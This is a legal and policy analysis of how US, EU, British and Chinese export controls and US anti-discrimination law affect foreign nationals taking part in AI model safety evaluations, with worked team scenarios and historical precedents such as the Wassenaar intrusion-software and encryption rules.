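A laboratory that refuses to hire foreigners to avoid export licensing risks violating employment discrimination law. *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*, 8 U.S.C. 1324b, restricts discrimination in hiring, recruitment and firing. It protects authorized workers from discrimination by national origin, though the Civil Rights Act of 1964 governs the claims it covers. It also protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most green-card holders from discrimination by citizenship status. An employer may discriminate by citizenship status if a law, regulation, executive order or government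 contract requires it, and may prefer a citizen over an equally qualified noncitizen.

Export rules rarely justify refusing to hire foreign nationals. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains that neither the EAR nor the ITAR contains hiring requirements. Both restrict what an employer may show a worker after hiring her.

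Several companies got this wrong. Honda Aircraft paid $44,626 in 2019 over at least 25 job postings that required a specific citizenship status. The Justice Department attributed the postings to a misunderstanding of the ITAR and EAR. General Motors paid $365,000. According to the Justice Department, its export checks required green-card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport, and it combined those checks with the Form I-9 process, in which an employer confirms that a new hire may work in the United States.

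The government sued SpaceX in 2023, alleging that the company had cited export law to reject refugees and people with asylum. It moved to drop the case in February 2025 (Axios, *DOJ moves to drop discrimination suit against Musk's SpaceX*, 2025). Enforcement has since turned toward employers that favor visa holders. The Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Obtains Settlement* announces a $255,420 penalty against Compunnel, which had discouraged US workers from applying for jobs. It was the ninth settlement since 2025, when the department relaunched its program to protect US workers. The statute hasn't changed, however, and a rejected applicant can file a charge herself, so a laboratory shouldn't treat this shift as permission to exclude refugees.

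A "US persons only" restriction is safer than a "US citizens only" one. The citizens-only rule excludes green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum, most of whom the statute protects, while the US-persons rule excludes mainly visa holders, who can't bring a citizenship-status claim under this section. A visa holder might still argue that the US-persons rule is a cover for national-origin discrimination, and the Justice Department advises employers not to use export rules to limit jobs by immigration status at all.

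A careful laboratory hires first and then restricts tasks. It asks about citizenship only when the job involves controlled information, explains why it is asking, and keeps the answers separate from the I-9 file. It also vets by role, giving the same questionnaire to everyone who can move model weights, including citizens. This gives the laboratory a better defense against a discrimination claim and makes it more likely to notice an American with a troubling foreign contract.

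In California, an employer that uses an outside firm to prepare an investigative report on a worker must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written consent and let the worker request a copy under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they don't want to give a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Just Security proposes that Congress override these state procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. The case for this is reasonable if the set stays small, but the right to a copy also lets a worker discover that an investigator has confused her with someone else.

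### A four-week evaluation with five testers

Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco has four weeks to test an unreleased model for biological and cyber risks. Besides its American lead, the team has a Canadian, a Briton, an Indian, a Chinese national and a US permanent resident. All five are regular employees, and nobody has a license yet. Each foreign tester has only ever held one nationality and has no permanent residence elsewhere. The laboratory is registered with DDTC, and no is-informed letter covers the model. The cyber tasks involve only commercial software, so they are unlikely to expose testers to munitions data.

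| Tester | Permitted from the first day | Route to the rest | Likely wait | Work to wall off until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US permanent resident | Everything, including raw biological answers | None needed | None | None |
| Canadian | Writing questions; grading screened biological answers; cyber work that needs no license | BIS license for ricin and saxitoxin; DSP-5 for military agents | A month or more for each | Raw biological answers; any cyber technology the laboratory hasn't cleared for her |
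| Briton | The same as the Canadian | The same | A month or more for each | The same |
| Indian | The same as the Canadian | The same | A month or more for each, perhaps longer for the DSP-5 | The same |
| Chinese national | Writing questions; statistics; scoring tools without controlled content; total scores | BIS license for controlled biology and perhaps cyber; no realistic ITAR route | 39 to 90 days at BIS, plus pauses | Live biological and cyber testing, controlled answer keys and unredacted reports |

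India belongs to the Australia Group, so the Indian tester can read production technology for most listed pathogens without a license, as the Canadian and British testers can. This treatment is not limited to close military allies. The barrier for all three is that a raw answer from the model might contain ricin technology or data on a military agent.

The Chinese tester's other ties can still affect whether the laboratory needs a license. BIS's FAQs, which date from before 2013, give the example of an Indian on sabbatical from an organization on the Entity List (a Commerce Department list of restricted organizations). Releasing technology to him requires a license even if the technology isn't otherwise controlled for India, because BIS treats it as a release to the employer he will go back to. If he had left that job for good, the laboratory would need a license only for technology that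 the control list restricts for India. The laboratory should ask whether the Chinese tester will also go back to an employer on the Entity List.

The Briton and the Canadian might benefit from the faster arms licensing in *22 CFR Part 126*, but it's unclear whether a release to an employee in California would qualify. Even if it did, the 45-day limit for processing a license is longer than the evaluation.

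For the cyber half, the laboratory checks the control list, the Country Chart and then License Exception ACE, which is limited by country and end user. It should determine whether ACE covers the Chinese tester before testing begins. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, so the laboratory can also let foreign testers run a compiled version of its attack harness while keeping the source code from anyone who lacks authorization. The exploits that the model writes are often source code, so the rule can still apply to the test results.

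The permanent resident can do everything the lead can, even if she was born in Beijing and still travels on a Chinese passport. The laboratory needs proof that she is a US person, but demanding that passport would repeat General Motors' mistake. If she became eligible for citizenship years ago and never applied, the discrimination statute may no longer protect her, but she remains a US person under the export rules.

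In week one, all five write questions from their own knowledge. The lead and the permanent resident combine them into an answer key and remove anything controlled from the copies that the others receive. The laboratory also files for the licenses if it hasn't already, mainly for the next evaluation.

In weeks two and three, the lead and the permanent resident run the biological prompts and read each answer first. They pass cleared answers to the Canadian, the Briton and the Indian, who suggest the next question and also run the cyber tasks that the laboratory has cleared for them. The Chinese tester analyzes the scores.

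In week four, the foreign testers grade cleared material, and the US persons handle the rest. The engineers who repair the safeguards need the same checks.

The first reading is the bottleneck. If the model gives 2,000 answers about biology and each takes five minutes to screen, the screening takes about 167 hours. That would fill slightly more than two 40-hour weeks for two people, leaving them no time to think about what the model is doing. An automated check could clear the obvious refusals and textbook answers, but the hard cases would take much longer than five minutes each.

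Applying for licenses three months earlier would help more than any of these arrangements. The Canadian, the Briton and the Indian could then probably read most raw biological answers from the first day, within the subjects their licenses describe. The Chinese tester might have a BIS license, but the laboratory would still have to keep her away from prompts likely to produce munitions data.

### How many researchers a nationality rule would affect

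The evidence on foreign talent is plentiful, but most of it measures something other than legal status.

CSET estimates that 70 percent of leading US researchers are foreign-born or foreign-educated. It started from AI papers published between 2010 and 2021 and took the top 100 authors by number of papers, by citations and by h-index, a measure that combines the two. This gave 217 people, whose positions it checked as of September 2022. Fifty came from China, 14 from India and 10 from Britain. About 74 percent had held university posts while publishing, and most were late in their careers or retired. Because the sample is made up of eminent researchers, the estimate is a poor guide to who runs evaluations at a company in 2026.

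Data from conference papers include younger researchers. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* uses the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for origin. VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* reports the tracker's results for authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2022, 38 percent of top researchers at US institutions had first degrees from China, up from 27 percent in 2019, and 37 percent had first degrees from the United States.

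Later figures conflict. Just Security's statistic that 72 percent of China-educated researchers work in the United States appears to come from version 3.0 of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which puts the share still working in China at only 11 percent. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly 70 percent of researchers with Chinese first degrees were in China in 2025, more than double the share in 2019. Version 3.0 is meant to count every author of accepted papers at three conferences, but it finds only 4,622 researchers from 9,087 papers, and most AI papers have several authors. It also leaves out purely industry authors where possible. The 72 percent figure therefore deserves little weight, and the pool of Chinese researchers who choose to work in the United States may be shrinking.

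Visa data come closer to the legal question, because nearly everyone on an H-1B is a foreign person. The Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that H-1B workers make up 4.3 percent of the US AI workforce, based on approved labor applications, which employers file before the visa petition. The estimate covers far more jobs than frontier research and leaves out workers on other visas. Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H-1B visas* (2026) found that Anthropic's approved labor applications rose from 10 in the second quarter of 2025 to 59 a year later, and OpenAI's from 20 to 63. Not every application leads to a hire, but both companies are plainly recruiting more people whom the deemed-export rule covers.

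### Testing with US persons only

With a US-persons-only rule, the laboratory in the example would avoid up to seven license applications, four to BIS (one for each foreign tester) and three to DDTC (one for each tester with a realistic chance of approval). Nobody would have to screen answers before colleagues on the team read them, and only people entitled to read an unexpected answer about a military agent would see it. A small company with a three-week deadline and enough American biologists could reasonably choose this rule.

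Limiting the team to US citizens would save less work than it seems to. The laboratory would still have to classify its reports before sending them to foreign safeguard engineers or to Britain's AI Security Institute. It would still have to vet the testers, since citizens can leak transcripts too. The limits on US persons' support for weapons programs would also still apply.

Barring foreign nationals from a test team would mainly reduce its expertise, because many of the few qualified specialists are foreign. If the remaining testers miss a dangerous answer because none of them knows the family of viruses involved, the public model may later give the same answer to users in any country. A ban could also hurt recruitment. Chinese engineers told the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that US customs officers had confiscated and searched devices belonging to them or people they knew, and being barred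 from testing would give such researchers another reason to work elsewhere.

Whether to limit the team to US persons depends on the subject being tested. For military biological agents, a foreign tester needs a license that may never be granted, so a US-person team is often the only one a laboratory can assemble in time. For attacks on commercial software, much of the material may need no license at all, and excluding a Canadian tester would shrink the team while adding very little legal protection.

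## Rules in Britain, the European Union and China

An American license satisfies only American law. A partner in London or Paris may also need permission under local law to send results back or pass them on.

The United States, Britain and the EU use many of the same terms because they base their control lists largely on the same multilateral agreements. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that the international standard, like the EAR, limits controlled technology to what is "required" for a listed item. But some states apply the shared terms more strictly than others, so a test report could need a license in one country and not in another. States also define "export" differently.

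### The European Union's rule on transfers

The EU's dual-use law, Regulation 2021/821, applies directly in every member state, but national authorities issue the licenses. Article 2 defines exports to include sending listed software or technology outside the EU's customs territory by email, telephone or any other electronic means. The definition also covers making it available electronically to someone outside that territory, so giving that person access to a shared folder can count as an export.

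This definition does not depend on the reader's nationality. A Brazilian scientist can read a controlled transcript in a Paris office without any export taking place, but there may be an export if her French colleague opens the same file on a trip to Brazil. Listed technology can move between EU countries without a license, except for a short list of the most sensitive items. A general authorization, EU001, also covers many exports to the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and a few other partners, but it too excludes sensitive items.

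The regulation has separate rules for technical assistance, which covers support with development, manufacture or testing, including advice, training and passing on skills. Assistance counts if someone gives it from the EU into a non-EU country, if an EU resident gives it abroad, or if an EU resident gives it to a resident of a non-EU country who is temporarily in the EU. The last case comes closest to an American deemed export, but it depends on where the recipient lives, so it covers help given to a scientist visiting from São Paulo but not to a Brazilian who has settled in Paris.

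Even then, Article 8 requires an authorization only if the assistance relates to a listed item and the authorities have told the provider that the item may be meant for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, their missiles, or certain military uses. A provider who knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require an authorization. The article exempts help given to residents of the EU001 countries, which include Britain. A French specialist could therefore teach British evaluators how to score a model's answers without needing an authorization under Article 8.

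The EU's research exemption also differs from the American one. The EU exempts public information and "basic scientific research", meaning work aimed mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles rather than at a practical goal. The American exclusion depends chiefly on whether the researchers are free to publish. A university team that tests a model to help a company decide whether to release it could qualify for the American exclusion if it intends to publish everything. However, the team's practical aim makes the European exemption doubtful until the results are public.

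Regulation 2021/821 does not cover military items. Member states license those under their own laws, so exporting a report on a military biological agent from Paris falls under French law.

### Britain's controls on transfers and weapons assistance

Great Britain kept a version of the EU's earlier dual-use regulation after Brexit, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU one. The Export Control Order 2008 also covers military technology and adds several purely British controls. As in the EU, emailing listed technology abroad can require a license, but a conversation with a colleague in London is not an export just because the colleague is a foreign national.

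Britain can require a license even to hand over technology face to face inside the country if the person sharing it knows that it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction outside the country, or if the government has said so. A similar rule covers technical assistance to people abroad. Neither rule requires the technology to be on a control list.

Both the British and EU texts define weapons-related use broadly. Alongside development and production, they list the "detection" and "identification" of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A project on sensors for nerve agents could therefore be covered despite its defensive purpose. An ordinary model evaluation probably would not be, because it does not detect or identify weapons. A lawyer would want to examine more closely a test of how well a model helps people recognize an attack.

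### Clearance for foreign students

Britain uses nationality when it decides whom to admit to sensitive fields. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), many foreign postgraduate students and researchers need a certificate before they can apply for a visa. The Foreign Office runs the scheme, which covers subjects in which knowledge could help develop weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional arms, including parts of biology, chemistry, engineering and computing. Nationals of EU countries, the United States, Canada, Japan and some other partners are exempt.

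India is not on the list of countries exempt from ATAS. An Indian biologist may therefore need an ATAS certificate to start a doctorate on listed pathogens in Manchester, although she could receive production technology for most of them in California without a license. The certificate spares her from needing new permission for each document she reads in the laboratory. It covers one course or research project, so a change of topic can require another certificate. It also doesn't replace an export license if she emails controlled results to Delhi.

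### China's Announcement No. 48

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Exporters need a license to export restricted technology and cannot export prohibited technology at all.

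Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, a magazine article, sets out the thresholds. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model met any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The United States used the first figure in its own control on model weights, which it has since withdrawn. The second would catch models that the first misses, because many very large models use only a fraction of their parameters at each step. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per example, a model that uses 50 billion of its 2 trillion parameters at a time would need about 333 trillion examples to reach 10^26 operations, but it would meet the parameter threshold before training began. The ranking is the hardest condition to plan around,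 since a competitor's release can push a model out of the top ten overnight.

Whatever a model's size, the draft would also restrict its export if it was trained on what China classes as "important data" and prohibit its export if it was trained on "core data".

Rong names Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 as Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters. The draft excludes technology that is already public, which exempts the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, but its weights are also public. According to Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026), future open releases could get an automatic license.

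The controls would apply when restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it, the ministry's spokesperson said in CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions* (2026). Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as a transfer, although a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic license. Letting foreigners use the model through an API, app or website would not count. In June the US Commerce Department had taken the opposite position on access, which Mayer Brown called novel.

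China's position may still change. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

Two cyber entries in the draft bear directly on safety testing. One would prohibit exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and the other would restrict exports of technology for using AI to find vulnerabilities. A Chinese team that built an automated harness for cyber evaluations might be unable to share it with a partner in London. The spokesperson offered automatic licenses for joint research that uses overseas resources, which could make it easier to share technology under the restricted entry. None of the announced concessions is specifically for safety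 evaluation.

### The registration duty

The restrictions are still a draft, but one part of Announcement No. 48 took effect on the day of publication. Anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the export online, even if the transfer had already begun. The duty applies in four situations:

- the exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- the exporter licenses technology in China for use abroad;
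- the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity;
- the ministry specifically requires registration.

The third can apply when no file leaves China. Rong connects the draft to the case of Manus, a Chinese-built AI agent whose company moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to be bought by Meta. Chinese regulators ordered the parties to undo the deal in April 2026.

The exporter decides whether its technology is on the list, then reports the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. The announcement sets no waiting period and describes no approval step. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is the "China AI Ban" About?* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster. That suggests registration can be quick for prominent companies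 doing things the government wants to encourage, but it is weak evidence of how officials would treat the transfer of a closed model.

The public comment period closed on November 15. As of early December, the ministries appear not to have published a final catalogue. The registration duty lasts until a revised catalogue takes effect, so it still applies.

### Britain's AI Security Institute tests an American model

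Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco gives the institute access to an unreleased model through an API. Staff in London spend two weeks asking the model about pathogens, then send the laboratory a report. A different law governs each stage.

| Transfer | Law that governs it | Is there a government route? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts go from London to California | British, if they contain listed technology | Probably, if the institute itself sends them |
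| Answers go from California to London | American | Yes for most EAR biology, through License Exception GOV; not for ITAR data on biological agents |
| A Brazilian member of staff reads the answers in London | American rules on onward disclosure; British law only if there is a known weapons use | GOV may help with EAR data; ITAR data need their own authorization |
| The report goes from London to California | British | Probably, if the institute itself sends it |
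| The laboratory shows the report to its own foreign engineers | American | No, in the ordinary case |

It is easy to overlook that a prompt can itself be an export. A specialist in Britain who types an unpublished production step into a model hosted in California has sent that step to the United States. If the step is listed technology, sending it counts as an export under British rules, even before the model replies.

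The institute's main option for the answers is License Exception GOV, but the exception would not have restored access in June 2026, because the Commerce Department's letter required an individual license.

In Britain, whether a report needs an export license can depend on who sends it. A British statute normally binds the government only if it does so expressly or by necessary implication. The institute is part of a government department, so it may be able to send its report without a license. A private contractor that wrote the same report should not count on this. It would first check whether a general license for dual-use exports to the United States covers the contents, and would need to check any military technology separately.

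Sending American data back to the United States is not a reexport, because a reexport goes from one foreign country to another. But once the report arrives in San Francisco, the deemed-export rule applies to it as to any other document. A Chinese engineer there might need a license to read a finding that a Chinese colleague in London could discuss freely under British law.

If the institute also sends the report to the European Commission in Brussels, the transfer is a British export and, for any controlled American content, an American reexport. EU export controls apply if Commission staff then forward listed technology outside the EU.

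Testing an unreleased Chinese model would raise fewer questions about access. Under the ministry's explanation, querying the model from London through an API would fall outside the draft controls. If the developer sent the weights to London, it would be exporting them. Licensing the weights for use abroad would already require registration if the model met one of the thresholds.

### Nationality and location compared

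The five-person team in San Francisco, with its Canadian, British, Indian and Chinese testers, might need seven license applications before everyone could do as much of the work as the law allows. If the same people worked in London on a British model, British export law would normally not require a license for them to read the model's answers, so they could start on the first day and discuss surprising results in person.

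Under location-based rules, a tester who takes her laptop to a conference in Singapore may need a license to open a file that she reads every day at home. A team may also need a license to share files with a remote specialist it hires in Brazil. Laboratories have to track where people log in. This is easier to automate than recording every citizenship they have held, but a virtual private network can disguise a person's location.

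The best argument for the American rule is that people take their knowledge with them when they leave a country. If a foreign tester memorizes a production step in London and later moves home, customs checks cannot stop her from taking it with her. British law might still restrict her from knowingly using it to help a weapons program, but by then the knowledge has left the country. Requiring a deemed-export license makes the government consider that risk before she learns anything.

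However, citizenship only roughly predicts who will leak. The American rule requires a license for a Canadian who intends to stay in California for life, but not for a US citizen about to take a job in Beijing. Neither approach stops someone who deliberately passes on secrets. SIPRI points out that governments have trouble detecting electronic transfers and depend on audits and digital forensics to prove violations. Reliable figures on leaks from evaluations are lacking, so it is hard to say how much the extra American licenses improve security.

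Britain's rules seem better suited to a research team of mixed nationalities. ATAS screens some foreign researchers once, before they arrive, and the export rules then apply when information leaves the country. A researcher who passes can work with her colleagues without waiting for a new license whenever the subject changes. But the screening depends heavily on nationality and can miss a person whose loyalties or finances change later.

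A British evaluator loses much of that advantage when the model is American. US export controls still apply to American technology in the London office, so the institute may have to check a colleague's citizenships before showing her one of the model's answers.

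## Earlier controls that were rewritten to spare researchers

Export rules restricted legitimate researchers long before anyone tested AI models for dangerous abilities. The United States has had to narrow its controls for cryptographers, people who look for software flaws, and engineers who write technical standards. In 2024 it also included relief for foreign staff in new controls on quantum computers and advanced chips. The control on hacking tools, which affected people who look for software flaws, is the closest of these to model testing.

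### Intrusion software

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, agreed to restrict tools for "intrusion software". Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) says the controls target surveillance tools popularly known as "state trojans" or spyware.

The entry controlled systems and software designed for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software, along with technology for developing such software, but not the intrusion software itself. This exclusion was apparently meant to let researchers keep exchanging exploits, the pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw.

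Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014), in a critique of the Wassenaar definitions, argued that this two-step design would hold back the research it was meant to spare. Security research advances by automating manual work, and the entry restricted that automation. One of their examples is a program that finds a bug and writes a working attack on it. The attack proves that the bug is serious, so developers know to fix it first. The entry exempted debuggers only as whole products, so it could still cover the components engineers use to build new ones.

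The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed an American version. It would have required a license for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. The controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". The bureau would have presumed denial for anything that supported zero-day exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the software's maker. EFF (2015), a digital rights group, said the proposal went much further than the British version, which did not try to control exploits themselves.

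BIS received almost 300 comments. Martin and Willis (2015) of Google warned that the company might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses, because the rule could cover emails, bug trackers and some in-person conversations. They wanted a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to a manufacturer, and they wanted Google to be free to share information with its own engineers wherever they worked. BIS had published answers to common questions, but Bratus (2015) told the bureau that the rule's wording was still too broad and ambiguous.

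These were mostly predictions, because the American rule never took effect in that form. The best-known report of actual harm came from Japan, which had already adopted the entry. HP withdrew from a 2015 contest there in which researchers demonstrate attacks on phones and the sponsor immediately passes the details to the manufacturers. An HP manager told Threatpost, a security news site, that the company saw no easy way to get licenses in real time. HP reportedly spent $1 million on legal advice. The manager would not confirm that figure, but the contest's organizer defended it.

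The organizer also found Canada's version of the rule much clearer than Japan's, so the Wassenaar wording was not the only problem. Zero Day Initiative's *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 returns to Tokyo* (2017) announced that the contest would return that year, with registration closing in October. Wassenaar's members did not publish their corrections until December, so the new wording cannot explain the return.

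The United States had dropped its proposal and gone back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes three resulting changes:

- The phrase "command and control" replaced the broader language about operating and communicating with intrusion software.
- The software entry no longer covered programs that only deliver ordinary updates with the owner's permission.
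- The technology entry no longer covered information that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

Incident response means sharing necessary information about a security incident with the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. Virus Bulletin welcomed both exclusions in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017).

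### License Exception ACE

BIS adopted the corrected entries in October 2021, and they took effect in March 2022. BIS also added License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports) for tools and technology that the entries still covered. As of August 2026, the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* sets four main limits.

| Limit | What ACE does not allow |
|---|---|
| Country | Exports to Country Groups E:1 and E:2, which include Iran, or releases to their nationals |
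| Government users | Exports to government bodies of Country Group D countries, such as China, or to people acting for them |
| Private users | Exports to users located in Country Groups D:1 and D:5, which also include China |
| Use | Any export if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's permission |

The limits on users have exceptions. For example, computer emergency teams in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan can receive items to deal with an incident. Banks, insurers, hospitals and American subsidiaries in China can receive most hacking-related items.

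The limit on private users does not apply to deemed exports. The Chinese tester in San Francisco can therefore receive the source code of a controlled attack harness under ACE if she is not acting for a government, the use is authorized, and no other rule requires a license. If she moved to Beijing, sending her the same code would usually require a license. An Iranian tester could not receive the code under ACE in either city.

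BIS expected about 170 additional license applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. Google had forecast far more licenses, but under the stricter 2015 proposal. BIS based part of its figure on general telecommunications and computing exports, which are a poor guide to how often researchers share exploits.

Some complaints remained after the rewrite. One company objected that before communicating with a foreign bug hunter, it would have to check whether they worked for a government. BIS kept the requirement because a government in Group D could otherwise get the tools through an intermediary, according to its 2022 final rule on GovInfo. Others wanted the exclusions to cover information that helps prevent attacks in general, as well as information for fixing a particular flaw. BIS did not change the definitions, but said that much of this sharing was not controlled anyway and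 promised more guidance. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) concluded that ACE depended so heavily on the facts of each case that it would help with only a narrow set of exports.

In AI testing, the exclusion for vulnerability disclosure fits a red-teamer who reports a jailbreak to the model's developer better than it fits an evaluator who sends results to a government institute that cannot fix the model. The comparison is weaker still in biology, because a software flaw loses most of its danger once users install the fix, but a production step for a toxin remains dangerous after the developer has taught the model to withhold it. ACE's test of permission also fits biology poorly, since a computer's owner can make a test attack legitimate by agreeing to it, but nobody can give equivalent consent for a pathogen recipe.

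### Encryption and public source code

In the early 1990s the Munitions List covered software with the "capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". That included ordinary academic cryptography. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The department said he did.

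Bernstein sued in 1995. He said he was "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm", present it at academic conferences, or publish it in journals or online discussion groups (Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025). A federal district court agreed in 1996 that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, an unlawful requirement to get the government's permission before speaking.

Even after most commercial encryption moved to the Commerce Department's list at the end of 1996, posting source code online could still require a license. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled for Bernstein. Its reasoning covered source code, which programmers read and discuss, but not object code. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case.

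In January 2000, the Commerce Department began letting anyone post publicly available encryption source code without a license, provided they sent the government its web address or a copy. In 2021 the department dropped that notice requirement except for code that uses non-standard cryptography, so open-source developers can now publish most encryption code without contacting the government.

*Bernstein* is famous, but Mark and Scher point out that it is not binding precedent and that courts have since looked at how functional the software is. An AI laboratory could cite the case to defend publishing a paper or the source code of a test, but would find it harder to defend access to a running model that way.

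The encryption correction also depends on publication, which makes it a poor precedent for the most sensitive evaluations. When an encryption method is published, other specialists can look for weaknesses and everyone can use it for protection, but publishing a model's best answer about a military pathogen would cause the harm that the evaluation was meant to prevent.

### Technical standards with listed companies present

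Competing companies have to agree on technical standards, such as how a phone connects to a network. In May 2019 BIS put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List and required a license to export any item subject to the EAR to it. An American engineer could therefore need a license to explain unpublished technology at a standards meeting that Huawei attended.

BIS saw part of the problem and within a week issued a temporary general license, a standing permission for a class of exports, that covered work on 5G standards. In June 2020 it replaced this license with a rule allowing companies to release certain low-level technology and software to Huawei in a "standards organization".

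The second rule was still too narrow. Other listed companies attended the same meetings, and participants often did not know which companies the others worked for. An interim final rule in the Federal Register (2024) reports that American companies stopped sharing information and that standards bodies came to see the United States as a less suitable place to meet. In September 2022 BIS extended the permission to more listed companies, provided the participants intended to publish the resulting standard. But the permission covered only companies listed under one section of the EAR, and BIS had added more than 400 under other sections since June 2020.

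In July 2024 BIS stopped extending the permission company by company and removed qualifying releases from the EAR's scope. The exclusion applies to all parties on the Entity List, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS amends EAR to expand standards related activity exemptions* (2024). Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department, BIS Issues New Rule To Help Safeguard U.S. Role* (2024) explains that the release must be for a published standard or one the participants intend to publish. BIS concluded that losing American influence over standards was a much greater security risk than letting listed companies see low-level technology.

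BIS relied largely on companies' accounts of the harm. Good figures on American participation before and after the change are hard to find, so it is unclear how much the 2024 rule helped.

An international group that writes a public standard for scoring AI evaluations could probably use the exclusion, even if a listed Chinese company took part. The group could not use it to exchange technology for producing a pathogen, because that technology is not low-level. BIS's reasoning applies more widely than the exclusion does, because keeping foreign specialists out of AI testing also harms security.

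### Foreign staff in quantum and chip work

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote relief for researchers at the same time as its controls on quantum computers and some advanced chips. Its *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions*, issued on September 6, 2024, created worldwide license requirements for these items and their technology, with a presumption of denial for exports to countries such as China. Without the relief, a company might have had to remove a Chinese engineer from a project she had worked on for years.

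The rule treated foreign staff in several ways:

- *Existing staff* could generally keep their access, including to future versions of the same technology.
- *Chip staff from China and other countries in Groups D:1 and D:5* had a stricter rule for one advanced transistor design, known as GAAFET. A general license covered employees and contractors already working for the company on September 6, but not later hires.
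- *Quantum staff from the same countries* had a general license with no cutoff date for hiring.

Both general licenses required annual reports and records, and neither covered anyone whom the end-use and end-user rules in part 744 prohibited. The new controls did not require a license to share the GAAFET technology with staff from close partner countries. BIS also exempted technology for some chip-etching equipment from the new deemed-export requirements altogether.

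BIS anticipated the problem, so there was no period of reported harm. But the general license for quantum staff was not necessarily permanent. BIS asked the public what would happen if it removed the license, either then or later. There is little public evidence on the results, and it is hard to tell whether the annual reports have revealed any misuse.

A general license that requires reports would suit an AI laboratory's permanent test team fairly well, because the laboratory could describe what its foreign staff saw instead of predicting a model's answers in a license application. A hiring cutoff like the one for chips would work badly, because it would exclude a specialist brought in after a surprising result.

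The analogy also has a security problem. Using quantum technology takes equipment and a large team, so officials may have time to act on a worrying report. But a tester who leaks a usable recipe for a toxin could cause harm long before the annual report is due.

### The drafting devices compared

The four corrections used different ways to separate legitimate work from the exports that worried the government.

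| Control | What the correction relies on | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion software | Purpose of the exchange; under ACE, also the country, user and use | Four years to the new Wassenaar text; just over eight to ACE |
| Encryption | Publication, at first with notice to the government | Over seven years from Bernstein's request |
| Technical standards | Purpose, low-level content and an intention to publish | Five years, with partial relief within a week |
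| Quantum and chips | Country, date of hiring for some chip staff, and annual reports | None; BIS issued both together |

A purpose test can protect useful work regardless of the researcher's nationality, but anyone can claim a good purpose. The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure deals with this by also requiring that the recipient be responsible for fixing the flaw. An exclusion for "safety research" with no such requirement would be much easier to abuse.

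An exporter has to do more work to apply a test based on who the user is. A company that takes bug reports from strangers may struggle to find out which of them have government ties. A laboratory that already vets its testers would find this easier, though it could not learn from the vetting whether a trusted tester might misuse a recipe on her own.

Country lists are the easiest to apply, since the laboratory needs to know only the tester's citizenship and residence. They would help a Canadian who needs ricin technology if the government were willing to add an exception for partner countries, but they would not help a Chinese specialist, however reliable, unless the drafters treated deemed exports separately, as BIS did in ACE.

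Reporting avoids the wait for a license, which matters most in a three-week evaluation. But it gives the government no chance to stop a release, so it suits information that becomes dangerous slowly or that officials can still contain afterward.

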